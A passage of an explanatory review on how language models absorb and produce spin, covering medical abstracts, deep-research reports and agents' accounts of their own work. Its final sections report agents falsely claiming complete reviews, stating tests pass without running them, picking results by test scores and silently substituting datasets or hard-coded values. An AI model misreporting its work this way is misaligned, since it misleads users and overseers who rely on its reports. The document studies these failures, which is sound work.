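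Yun and colleagues report that models are more susceptible to spin than humans. The humans in this comparison were clinicians with research experience, and other people seem to be easier to sway. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news*, Boutron, Haneef and colleagues (2019) asked 900 people from an online health community, nearly all of them patients, the same question about benefit. Each read one news story about a drug study, either as published or rewritten without spin.

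| Type of study in the news story | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal or laboratory study | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0 to 2.3) |
| Early trial without randomization | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0 to 2.5) |
| Randomized trial | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4 to 3.2) |

These differences are two to three times as large as the clinicians'. They are also larger in standard deviations (0.7 to 0.9, compared with about 0.25 for the clinicians), so they don't merely reflect the models using more of the rating scale.

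The models' average of 3.38 points is larger still, but the texts aren't comparable. News stories tend to contain more spin and fewer figures than abstracts. The researchers also added warnings to the rewritten stories, such as that fewer than 1% of drugs tested on animals or cells are ever approved for patients, which probably widened the gap. The models were clearly more easily swayed than specialists, but nobody has given lay readers the 30 pairs of cancer abstracts, so it is unclear whether the models are also more easily swayed than an ordinary patient would be.

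### From spun abstract to plain-language summary

For the third task, the model had to explain each abstract so that a fifth grader (about age ten) could understand it. Three of the 22 models (GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the medical model OpenBioLLM 70B) then acted as judges, answering the same five questions about the treatments from the summaries alone. The treatments looked more beneficial in summaries of spun abstracts than in summaries of the rewritten ones, so the summaries kept at least some of the spin.

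Yun and colleagues print several of the summaries, which show how spin can survive even when a summary states the main result. OpenBioLLM summarised both versions of the abstract for a trial in patients with tumours in the brain. The two summaries give mostly the same facts, including that the treatment did not help patients live or stay independent for longer, but each takes its emphasis from its source abstract. The summary of the spun version ends by saying that the treatment lowered the risk of the tumours returning, while the other ends by saying that it was no better than observation for most outcomes.

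In a more serious case, Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B summarised the spun abstract of a leukaemia trial. It wrote that the medicine "didn't really change" survival, then that girls who got it did better than boys and that using it was "a good thing for survival". The summary of the rewritten abstract says plainly that the treatment was no better than the regular medicine.

The size of the effect is hard to interpret because models judged the summaries. When these three models rated the abstracts themselves, spin raised their ratings by 2.50 to 4.40 points, so spin in a summary probably affects their ratings more than it would a doctor's. Their ratings also differed from one another. In a second experiment on different abstracts, described below, the difference between the two sets of summaries was 0.80 points in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings and about 1.70 in those of each of the other two models. Yun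 and colleagues acknowledge that no patients or other lay readers rated the summaries.

The experiment also can't show whether models add spin, because it measures only the gap between summaries of spun abstracts and summaries of clean ones. If a model made every treatment sound two points better than its source did, scores for both sets would rise by two points and the gap would stay the same. Yun and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether models amplify spin. Coders would have to compare the summaries with their sources claim by claim to find out.

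### Three ways of warning the model

Yun and colleagues tried three changes to the rating prompt. All three gave the model a definition of spin and told it to be more sceptical of abstracts containing spin.

- **Correct label:** the prompt stated, truthfully, whether the abstract contained spin.
- **Own label:** the prompt stated as a fact whatever the model had answered in the earlier detection task, right or wrong.
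- **Detect, then interpret:** the model first answered whether the abstract contained spin and then gave its rating, in a single reply.

The table shows how many points higher eight of the 22 models rated the treatment's benefit after reading the spun version of an abstract.

| Model | No warning | Correct label | Own label | Detect, then interpret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
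| GPT-4o Mini | 3.57 | 1.80 | 2.27 | 1.33 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.50 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.40 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 2.10 |
| Med42 70B (medical) | 4.83 | 3.70 | 4.50 | 3.60 |
| AlpaCare 7B (medical) | 6.05 | 1.60 | 4.33 | −1.29 |
| BioMedGPT 7B (medical) | 1.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| **Average of all 22** | **3.38** | **1.94** | **2.59** | **1.14** |

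The correct label reduced the difference for 21 of the 22 models but removed less than half of it on average. Models told which abstracts were spun still rated the treatments in them almost two points higher. The difference in reported data may justify part of this remaining gap.

Asking for detection and interpretation in one reply reduced the difference for every model, and for 17 of them it did so more than supplying the correct label. This is odd, because the supplied label was always correct and a model's own verdict is sometimes wrong. All three prompts defined spin and advised scepticism, so neither can explain the result. Perhaps a model gives more weight to a verdict it has just written than to a label in the prompt, but the study did not test this.

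The combined prompt also narrowed the gap in ratings for models that were poor at detecting spin, which suggests that correct detection isn't the whole explanation. A smaller gap is only indirect evidence of better judgement, because a model that called every abstract spun might lower all its ratings, and the gap could then shrink because the scores were bunched near the bottom of the scale. AlpaCare overcorrected, rating the treatments 1.29 points lower after the spun abstracts than after the unspun ones.

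The colposcopy pair is a useful check because Yun and colleagues print GPT-4o Mini's scores for it. With the correct label, the model's ratings fell from 7 for the spun abstract and 3 for the other to 6 and 2, which left the gap unchanged. With its own label, they were 7 and 2, which widened the gap. With the combined prompt, they were 4 and 2. In this case, the combined prompt lowered the spun abstract's rating by three points and the other's by only one, as a good remedy should.

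Yun and colleagues tested these remedies only on ratings. They did not test whether looking for spin first helps a model write a less spun summary, which would matter more to most users.

### A second set of abstracts

Thirty pairs from one field of medicine is a small sample, so Yun and colleagues assembled another from 150 abstracts in which earlier researchers had found spin. The abstracts reported randomized trials in orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity. GPT-4o then wrote a spin-free version of each, following the instructions Boutron's group had given its human rewriters.

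The models again rated treatments higher after reading the spun versions, but the average difference was only 1.99 points. This doesn't show that models resist spin better outside cancer research, because GPT-4o may have left some of the spin in place, which would make the two versions more alike. The drop in average detection accuracy to 60% fits that explanation, though the spin in these abstracts may also have been subtler to begin with. There were no clinicians' ratings for comparison.

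The remedies also gave different results:

| Prompt | Cancer abstracts (30 pairs) | Second set (150 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | 3.38 | 1.99 |
| Correct label | 1.94 | 1.05 |
| Own label | 2.59 | 2.00 |
| Detect, then interpret | 1.14 | Some reduction, but less than with the correct label |

The correct label removed nearly half the difference, much as before, but the model's own label removed none of it. Poor detection probably explains most of this failure. Suppose the words "contains spin" lower a model's rating by a fixed amount. A correct label lowers the ratings of only the spun abstracts, so the difference shrinks by the full amount. A label that is right 60% of the time lowers the ratings of about 60% of the spun abstracts but also about 40% of the clean ones, so the difference shrinks by only a fifth as much.

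Correct labels narrowed the gap in the second set by 0.94 points, so labels of this quality should have narrowed it by about 0.2, which would be easy to miss. For the cancer abstracts, where detection was 67% accurate, the same calculation predicts a reduction of about 0.5 points, and the actual reduction was 0.8. The calculation is crude because it treats 22 models as one, but it shows why giving a model its own verdict helps little unless the verdict is usually right.

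The combined prompt was clearly the best of the three on the cancer abstracts, but on the second, larger and more varied set it did worse than giving the models the correct label. A user reading an unfamiliar abstract has no correct label to supply, so the combined prompt may still be the best available option, but its benefit is likely to be smaller than the cancer results suggest.

### Newer models

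All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, and several, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, were already old when Yun and colleagues tested them. Many current models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which the rating prompt did not allow for. Such a model might look for spin without being asked, much as the combined prompt made the older models do. This is a guess, because no published study appears to have repeated the ratings on models from 2026.

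In a later, related study, *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch (2026) asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.5 whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its primary outcome. Given the title and abstract, the models were right for 96% to 97% of the trials. When Windisch edited the abstracts to reverse the reported outcome, the models' answers matched the altered text 96% to 99% of the time.

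So these models can read a plainly stated result, and they rely more on the text they are given than on anything they learned about the trial in training. That is usually useful, but it doesn't help when an abstract leaves out the main result. The test also measured only whether models could tell if a trial had succeeded. In Yun and colleagues' study, models that could recognise a spun abstract still overrated the treatment in it, so a model that correctly reports the primary outcome may still rate the treatment too highly.

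*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested whether the wording of a user's question affects a model's answer. The researchers gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, sets of trial abstracts and asked about the treatment with either positive wording, such as "Does X work for Y?", or negative wording, such as "Does X not work for Y?". Another model judged whether each answer said the evidence was for or against the treatment.

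When the models answered the same positive question twice, the two answers agreed 76.2% of the time. Agreement fell to 72.0% when one question was positive and the other negative. The drop was larger, from 78.4% to 70.7%, in four-turn conversations in which the user kept pressing the same view.

The drop of about four points is modest compared with the disagreement that occurred even when the question stayed the same, but it shows that a question's wording can still change how some newer models describe the same evidence. The result can't be compared directly with the 3.38 points, because the spin here would come from the user's question, and the abstracts were the same for both versions.

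## Research reports that draw on many sources

A report that draws on 30 sources is much harder to check than a summary of one paper, because a reader may need to read all 30 to judge a single conclusion. Several companies now offer deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports of this kind.

Early versions of these agents often gave only one side of an argument. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put debate questions to several of them and counted an answer as one-sided unless it included points both for and against. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers 55% of the time, and Microsoft Copilot's did so 95% of the time.

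In October 2026, Singha Roy and colleagues published a method for measuring smoothing in reports that draw on many sources. Smoothing occurs when a conclusion has some support but is more decisive than the sources together allow.

A simpler approach is to count the sources for and against a claim. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to classify each document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it, and flags any claim with documents on both sides. But this can miss smoothing, because every document may support a claim that omits the conditions under which it holds.

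### One claim, step by step

SmoothScore, a method by Singha Roy and colleagues, has five steps. They illustrate it with a report on whether reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, will become the main way to train models to reason.

GPT-5-mini first picks out the report's main conclusions, usually four to eight, and copies each one with its hedges and conditions. One conclusion was that reinforcement learning "will become a mainstream component of reasoning-model training", especially with verifiable rewards, which are based on a definite check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

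The same model then searches the full text of every document the report cites, once for evidence that supports the claim and once for evidence that contradicts or limits it. It found 61 supporting items, including a model whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this kind of training. It also found 77 items that contradict or limit the claim, including one in which researchers built a strong reasoning model from only 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning.

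The third step is to list the aspects of the claim that the documents discuss, and the fourth is to assign each item to an aspect, so that findings on the same point appear together. Gains on tasks with definite answers had 31 supporting items and 9 opposing ones. This was the only aspect with more supporting items than opposing ones. The others included cost and the reliability of the checks.

Finally, a larger model, GPT-5, judges how much the claim would have to change to represent the evidence fairly.

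| Score | Change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Add a caveat; the conclusion otherwise stands |
| 3 | Change something central, such as the scope or certainty; the general direction survives |
| 4 | Narrow the conclusion substantially, or present the evidence as mixed |
| 5 | Replace the conclusion |

Singha Roy and colleagues call claims that score 3 or more materially smoothed, and those that score 4 or 5 severely smoothed.

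The judge gave the claim about reinforcement learning a 2 because it lacked the caveat that the method will be mainstream where reliable checks exist. Most items were opposing, but the judge is instructed not to treat the number of items as a sign of consensus, and few of the opposing items conflict with a forecast that the method will be "a mainstream component".

Even a score of 2 may be harsh. The judge acknowledged that the claim didn't present reinforcement learning as the only approach, but marked the claim down partly because other approaches also work.

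### Results for seven systems

The test used 65 questions from ResearcherBench, a dataset about current AI research, and 60 from three other datasets. Four of the systems were general models with a web search tool, and the other three were dedicated research agents. Together they produced about 5,700 conclusions. The table combines results from all four datasets.

| System | Materially smoothed (3 or more) | Range across datasets | Severely smoothed (4 or 5) |
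|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 26% | 25–27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 28% | 23–32% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% | 45–54% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 56% | 46–60% | 6% |
| QUEST (open-source) | 61% | 55–73% | 16% |
| DR Tulu (open-source) | 63% | 59–68% | 9% |
| Gemini Deep Research (Google) | 91% | 85–93% | 33% |

Most flagged conclusions scored 3, which means they pointed in the right direction but lacked an important qualification. Scores of 5 were rare for every system except QUEST, which reached 7% on one dataset.

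Gemini's reports were also the longest, at nearly 5,000 words, and cited the most documents, averaging 31 to 49 depending on the dataset. Systems that cited more documents tended to smooth more (a correlation of 0.37), but among reports by the same system the correlation was only 0.03. Something other than the number of sources probably explains why some systems smooth more than others.

SmoothScore compares each report only with the documents the report cites, so an agent could get a good score by citing a few sources that agree with one another and ignoring the rest of the literature.

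### Three ways to smooth

Singha Roy and colleagues describe three recurring patterns. They don't report how often each occurs, and the patterns can overlap.

The first is unsupported composition, in which an agent combines separate findings into a conclusion that none of the sources tested. One report recommended three techniques for running large models more efficiently and stated that using them together "ensures" that very large models stay fast. Each technique can save computation in some settings, but none of the evidence covered all three in combination, and each adds overhead that could cancel the savings. This claim scored 3.

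Scope expansion means stating a result from one setting as a general rule. In one example, which scored 4, a report claimed that a family of image-recognition models needs "substantially fewer parameters" and is "less prone to overfitting", meaning less likely to memorise its training examples. Some of these models had done well with less computation in particular comparisons, but the models in this family are often at least as large as their rivals, and with little data they can be more prone to overfitting.

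Premature closure means describing an open question as if it were settled. One report discussed a technique that lets institutions such as hospitals train a shared model without pooling their records. In a claim that scored 5, the report stated that the technique "fundamentally resolves" differences between the institutions' data while "strictly preserving" privacy. According to the sources, the technique reduces both problems, but performance still falls as the data become more varied, and privacy attacks remain possible.

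The wording of the question also seems to matter. Singha Roy and colleagues noticed more smoothing in broad overviews of a topic and when a question asked which of two approaches was more promising, perhaps because the agent drops qualifications to justify its choice. They give examples but no rates, so these observations need further testing.

### How far to trust the percentages

Two of the researchers checked the judge by independently scoring 73 claims by Luna, DR Tulu and Gemini without knowing which system had written them. The judge gave the same score as the first researcher on 56% of the claims and came within one point on 93%. The two researchers agreed with each other about as often (58% and 96%).

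The first researcher also gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the claims that the judge had scored 3 or more. If that rate held for all of Gemini's conclusions, this researcher would rate about 57% of them as materially smoothed, plus some of the 9% that the judge passed. The total would be at most 65%, well below the 91% in the table.

The same correction would reduce Luna's 28% to 17%, but here the missing information matters more. The judge passed 72% of Luna's conclusions, and Singha Roy and colleagues don't report how many passed claims the researcher would have flagged. The average scores suggest that there were some:

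| Average score given by | Luna | DR Tulu | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| First researcher | 1.96 | 2.16 | 2.71 |
| GPT-5 (the judge used) | 1.71 | 2.60 | 3.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.33 | 2.96 | 3.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.88 | 3.32 | 4.42 |

GPT-5 rated Luna more favourably than the researcher did, and the other two less favourably. The gap between Luna and Gemini was 1.33 points in GPT-5's scores and 0.75 in the researcher's.

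The researcher and all three models put the three systems in the same order, so that ranking is fairly reliable, but the percentages are much less so. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored Luna's claims almost as severely as GPT-5 scored Gemini's, so most of Luna's conclusions might have counted as smoothed with a different judge.

The check also included no reports by Claude models, so the large gap between OpenAI's and Anthropic's results rests entirely on scores given by an OpenAI model.

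### Agents rarely open the pages they cite

Agents can miss a source's qualifications because they never read them. A web search returns a short extract from each page, and an agent has to take a further step to open the page. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and in 45 of its 65 reports it opened none of the documents it cited. The extracts it relied on instead had a median length of 585 characters.

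Among the other systems, Sol opened 25% of the pages it cited across all four datasets, Sonnet 5 opened 2%, Opus 5.5 1%, and DR Tulu 5 pages out of more than 2,000. Google's service doesn't show which pages Gemini opened. The figures for Sonnet 5 and Opus 5.5 may understate how much they read, because Anthropic encrypts their search results and outsiders can't tell how much of each page the models receive.

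QUEST visited 57% of the pages it cited, far more than any other system with known figures, yet 61% of its conclusions were materially smoothed. One explanation is that QUEST receives only extracts from the pages it visits. A second model reads each page and passes on only what relates to QUEST's stated search goal, which could easily leave out evidence against the conclusion.

Other studies link reading sources to accuracy. In *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), 6.4% of answers had unfaithful citations when models relied on search extracts alone, compared with 2.3% when they cited a page they had opened. This comparison is observational, so the questions or models may also have differed. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) reports an experiment in which showing a small model more of each source raised the share of cited claims that the source supported from 45% to 58%.

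Models that can search more don't necessarily cite more accurately, though. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of tool calls, such as searches, that two models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of cited claims that passed a check against the cited page fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Some of those failures may come from the scoring. Onweller and colleagues assumed that a citation at the end of a passage covers every uncited sentence before it, so they may have checked some sentences against a page that the model wasn't citing for them. Still, they applied the same rule at every search limit, and GPT-5.4's decline is very large.

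Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, asked agents medical questions that Cochrane reviews had already answered. They studied 20 of the agents' logs closely and found that 18 contained errors in combining the evidence. Some agents claimed that a treatment works when the evidence was "very uncertain", even after retrieving the Cochrane review.

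Not all of these errors made treatments look better. One agent wrote that early surgery for bleeding in the brain did not significantly improve survival or recovery, while the Cochrane review concluded that it may improve both. Jung and colleagues didn't count how many errors went in each direction, so their study is better evidence of poor synthesis than of spin. In September 2026, even the best model overall, GPT-6.1 Sol, covered only 45% of the facts in the reviews' conclusions when it had no access to the reviews.

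### Supplying the documents and asking for calibration

Singha Roy and colleagues tested two remedies on 61 of the ResearcherBench questions. The first turned off web search and gave the model the full text of every document its original report had cited. The second added instructions to keep each conclusion in line with the evidence. Luna and Sonnet 5 each wrote reports with neither remedy, with one, and with both.

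| Percentage of conclusions materially smoothed | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Each remedy alone had a modest effect, except that instructions helped Sonnet 5 considerably. Together they cut the rate by more than half for both models. The combined reduction exceeded the sum of the separate reductions, at 17 points rather than 10 for Luna and 36 rather than 27 for Sonnet 5. This makes sense because a model can't report a limitation it hasn't read, and it may leave out one it has read unless asked to include it.

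The improvement didn't come from writing less, since reports with both remedies were 1.3 to 1.4 times as long as the originals and contained only about 10% fewer main conclusions.

These instructions were much more specific than the request for accuracy that had seemed to backfire on older chatbots. They were also very close to the criteria by which the judge scored the reports:

| Instruction to the model | What the scoring penalises |
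|---|---|
| State the conditions in which a result was shown, and don't generalise beyond them | Scope expansion |
| Say where sources disagree | Hiding disagreement in the evidence |
| Don't combine separate findings into a stronger conclusion | Unsupported composition |
| Avoid conclusive language unless the sources clearly warrant it | Premature closure |
| Say so if the sources don't support a conclusion | A conclusion that the evidence never establishes |

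The model in effect received a summary of the marking scheme. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since a reader would want the model to avoid these faults. The judge also doesn't seem to reward cautious wording alone, because the same instructions hardly helped Luna when it lacked the documents. But the test doesn't show that the reports improved in ways the instructions didn't mention.

One published example shows how a disclaimer might improve a score without fixing the claim. Luna wrote that "the most credible approach" to training models across hospitals was a combination of several safeguards, which scored 3. With both remedies, it called the same combination "the strongest approach" and added that the documents didn't show that it eliminates the technical or legal barriers, which scored 1. The added disclaimer is accurate, but the claim that this approach is better than others remains.

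In another example, the original report on how models can keep old knowledge while learning new tasks recommended soft rather than permanent protection, a claim that scored 4. The revised claim lists both as options and scored 1. Singha Roy and colleagues say that the central takeaway stayed the same, but the revision dropped the recommendation. Dropping it may well be right, since the sources contained evidence for both approaches. But the scores only measure whether a claim is faithful to the evidence, so they can't show whether the reports also became less useful.

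Nobody checked the judge's scores on these new reports by hand, and all the questions were about AI research. The reduction is large enough that it probably reflects a real improvement, but its size could differ in medicine or with a human judge.

Liu and colleagues had less success with a similar combination. They gave three smaller models documents that disagreed with one another and asked for three-paragraph reports. With no special instructions, 51% to 54% of the claims were supported by some documents and contradicted by others. Asking the models to hedge and acknowledge conflicts lowered this share by only 1 to 2 percentage points. More detailed rules did no better overall, and for one model, Qwen3-32B, they raised the share from 54% to 56%.

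The scoring may explain part of this result. If a report says that one source found a benefit and another found none, ConflictScore can split the sentence into two claims and count each as disputed, even though the report describes the disagreement fairly. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem. The models they tested were also smaller than Luna and Sonnet 5, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict.

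### Revising a finished report

Singha Roy and colleagues also tested whether the evidence SmoothScore collected could improve finished reports. Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their ResearcherBench reports without web search. They were given either no new material, the full cited documents, or only the supporting and opposing evidence that SmoothScore had extracted. GPT-5 then scored the reports against the benchmark's expert-written criteria for a good answer.

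| | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original score | 68.3 | 64.4 |
| Change after revising with no new material | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| Change with the cited documents | +4.1 | +9.7 |
| Change with the extracted evidence | +4.4 | +12.0 |

The gains without new material were small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.22 and 0.38). Both kinds of new material produced clear gains. The extracted evidence worked at least as well as the full documents, although it was a tenth to a fifth as long.

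Length can't fully explain the higher scores. Longer reports may satisfy more of the criteria, and every revision made the reports longer, but the revisions without new material hardly scored better despite being 1.5 to 1.6 times as long as the originals. Those with new material were 2.0 to 2.9 times as long.

This test measured report quality, not smoothing. Singha Roy and colleagues didn't report SmoothScore results for the revised versions, so it is unknown whether those versions contained fewer overclaims. A revision without new material could have removed several overclaims without meeting any more of the quality criteria, and one with new material could have gained points by adding useful findings while leaving every overclaim in place.

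## AI agents describing their own experiments

The report that an AI agent writes after a long task may be the only part of its work that the user reads. Smyth and colleagues asked agents to review a set of files, logged which files each agent opened, and checked the agents' reports against the logs.

### Claiming to have read every file

The task had five versions. In two, the agent worked with documents, either turning a software team's backlog into a work plan or checking a collection of mathematical proofs. In the other three, it worked with code, for example looking for security flaws in a billing service. The files always fitted within the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, so the agent did not have to skip any for lack of space. The prompt also asked the agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

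Twelve models attempted each version 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three versions involving code, leaving 1,140 runs. A program counted a file as opened if the agent saw at least one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 runs (67.9%).

Claude Opus 4.8 then judged each agent's report against the list of unopened files. Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falsely claims a complete review or doesn't mention that files were left unopened. By that definition, 80.4% of the reports on incomplete reviews were misleading, with rates from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The table shows six of the models.

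| Model | Runs with an unopened file | Of these: false claim of a complete review | Silent about the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| **All twelve models** | **68%** | **53%** | **28%** | **20%** |

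A false claim to have read every file is an overclaim, and failing to mention the unread files is spin by omission. Neither is fabrication. Grok-4.6 would look like the most honest of the twelve models if only explicit claims counted, but two-thirds of its incomplete reviews did not mention the unread files.

Smyth and colleagues had also planted defects in the files. Agents that opened every file missed 32% of the defects, those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%, and those that admitted skipping files missed 77%. Admitting to skipped files was therefore not a sign of a better review, but users who read the admission at least know that defects may remain.

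These rates don't describe agents' work in general. Smyth and colleagues chose large sets of files with scattered evidence, partly because simpler sets didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also didn't count agents that opened every file and then said they hadn't.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, instead studied everyday use, in 5,851 sessions between programmers and coding agents. The final reports referred to only 9.4% of the agents' actions. Most of that gap is ordinary summarising, since the median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. But some reports described things that weren't in the log. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" after searching through the test files but never running them. The study can't show how common this is, because the model's checks of the claims agreed poorly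 with a human coder's (kappa 0.185).

### Inflated success and novelty

An agent has more room to exaggerate in a research paper than in a file review, because a paper has to explain what the results mean. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have models turn a machine-learning idea into a finished paper. Gemini 2.5 Pro planned the work and evaluated the results. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, ran the experiments and wrote the text.

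Three of the attempts failed. One was supposed to test a new way of planning ahead in unpredictable environments. When training ran too slowly, the agent switched to a simpler standard method but kept the original name. The test was also too easy, so the new method and the method it was compared with both got nearly perfect scores. In another attempt, a programming mistake gave the model zeros instead of the rewards it was supposed to learn from.

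Trehan and Chopra write that the models "consistently reported success despite clear failures". In drafts, the models called their work "the first ever paper" in its area or claimed "seminal contributions", regardless of the results. These novelty claims are spin. Keeping an ambitious name for an ordinary method is also an overclaim, while feeding a model zeros is an error. The agents caught some of their own faults at the evaluation stage, where they called the method's name a misnomer and rated the experiment with the zeros as a poor implementation of its plan.

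The fourth attempt produced a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted. The agents had tried to detect jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) by looking for inconsistent answers. The method failed, and the agent in charge of revisions turned the project into a study of why it failed. So an agent can abandon a positive claim when the evidence goes against it.

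Even so, the first draft of that paper played down its limitations, and the researchers edited it with Claude Code to tone down its claims. The checklist submitted with the paper describes the human role in the writing as a final "sanity check" and minor copy-editing, which seems to understate it. The published paper therefore isn't good evidence of what the agents would have claimed unaided. Trehan and Chopra also didn't count how often each fault occurred, and all the models date from 2025.

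### Choosing the best-looking result

Machine-learning researchers normally set aside some data as a test set and use it only once, at the end. If they try several methods on the test set and report only the best score, that score will be too high as an estimate of how well the method works, even though the method did achieve it on the test. For example, five methods might each get 70% right in the long run. On a test of 500 questions, each score would typically vary by about 2 points by chance, and if those variations are independent, the best of the five scores would average about 72.4%.

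Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose results by their test scores. Both systems run several experiments and score them to decide which to take further. Luo and colleagues collected 20 projects with five candidate experiments each, in which the candidate that did best on the training and validation data also did best on the test set. They then reversed the test scores and changed nothing else. A system that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices.

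| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, test scores reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, test scores reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation data | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation data | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

Both systems clearly used the test scores to choose among candidates, especially The AI Scientist v2. Reporting an experiment because of its test score is selective reporting, and therefore spin, unless the paper discloses the selection. But the experiment covered only this choice and didn't measure how much the finished papers exaggerated. The effect could be small, since with the 10,000 test examples that Luo and colleagues used, picking the best of five equally good methods would add only about half a point to the score.

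In another experiment, they found a more serious fault. They secretly mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so that no legitimate method could reliably score above 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported scores above 97% in 4 of 20 runs. It had replaced the dataset with a smaller or synthetic one, rather than using the test labels to get the answers, and its papers sometimes didn't disclose this. Agent Laboratory made a similar substitution in two runs and disclosed neither. Presenting a score on made-up data as a score on the real benchmark comes close to fabrication, even if the system did run the experiment.

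The systems didn't always choose the more flattering result. When Luo and colleagues gave them two equally valid measures of success and made one come out lower, neither system systematically reported the higher one. Agent Laboratory's choice depended mainly on which measure the instructions listed first.

Selective reporting has persisted since these 2025 systems. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) summarises a case from InnovationEval, a study that the research group Epoch AI published in October 2026. Agents did many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluators removed the selection.

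Readers are unlikely to notice these faults in the finished paper. Luo and colleagues asked a model to look for them in sets of projects, half of which had them. The model was right 51% of the time when given only the paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% when also given the logs and code.

### Invented numbers and misplaced numbers

Some studies of agent-written papers use "fabrication" to mean much more than invented data. In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues used a coding agent to compare 6,978 results from 144 AI-written papers with the accompanying code. The agent verified half of the results, couldn't settle 29%, and labelled 21% as fabricated. Researchers checked 144 of the supposed fabrications by hand and confirmed 142.

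However, Chen and colleagues count any mismatch between a paper and its code or results as a fabrication, even one caused by an honest programming mistake. When they had a model sort the mismatches by cause, about 40% involved simulated, hard-coded or mock values in place of real ones. These make up about 8% of all the results, which is a better estimate of fabrication in the ordinary sense. In one conference submission, the code set a success rate of 0.85 and added random noise, and the paper reported a success rate of 85.5%. Most of the other mismatches were wrong formulas, procedures that differed from the description, and numbers that didn't match the logs.

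The rate also varied widely between sources. FARS, the only 2026 system in the sample, had mismatches in 0.4% of its results and in 3 of its 30 papers. Across the groups of older papers, the share with at least one mismatch ranged from 43% to 82%.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined more recent agents, using papers from a benchmark called Into the Unknown, in which nine agents each attempted 15 open research problems in fields such as quantum computing and materials science. The benchmark's judge, GPT-6 Astra, passed only 21 of the 135 papers on research integrity. It found hard-coded values in 1% of the relevant checks, but 52% of its checks on whether the paper matched the code failed. Typical papers overstated how thorough the work was, claiming 400 rounds of training where the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions where the agent had run nine.

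To find out where unsupported numbers come from, people traced 211 reported results from a sample of the papers back to the agents' files. They found the right source for 158. Another 47 numbers were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and only 6 were missing from them. One paper credited its new method with a score that came from the baseline. Another reported a cost multiplier of 1.57, but that number appeared in the files only as a running time in seconds.

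The 53 unsupported numbers don't give an overall error rate, because the sample deliberately included extra results that a program had already matched to their sources. After Alfaqeeh and colleagues adjusted for this, about four in five unsupported numbers were still misplaced rather than missing. Even the missing ones may not have been invented, since an agent can calculate a value without saving it.

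Misplaced numbers are spin rather than plain error only if they mostly make the method look better. The study doesn't settle whether they do, because its labels didn't record whether each error favored the method. It does show that a coder can't verify a reported number just by searching the files for it, because that test accepted at least 87% of the unsupported numbers.

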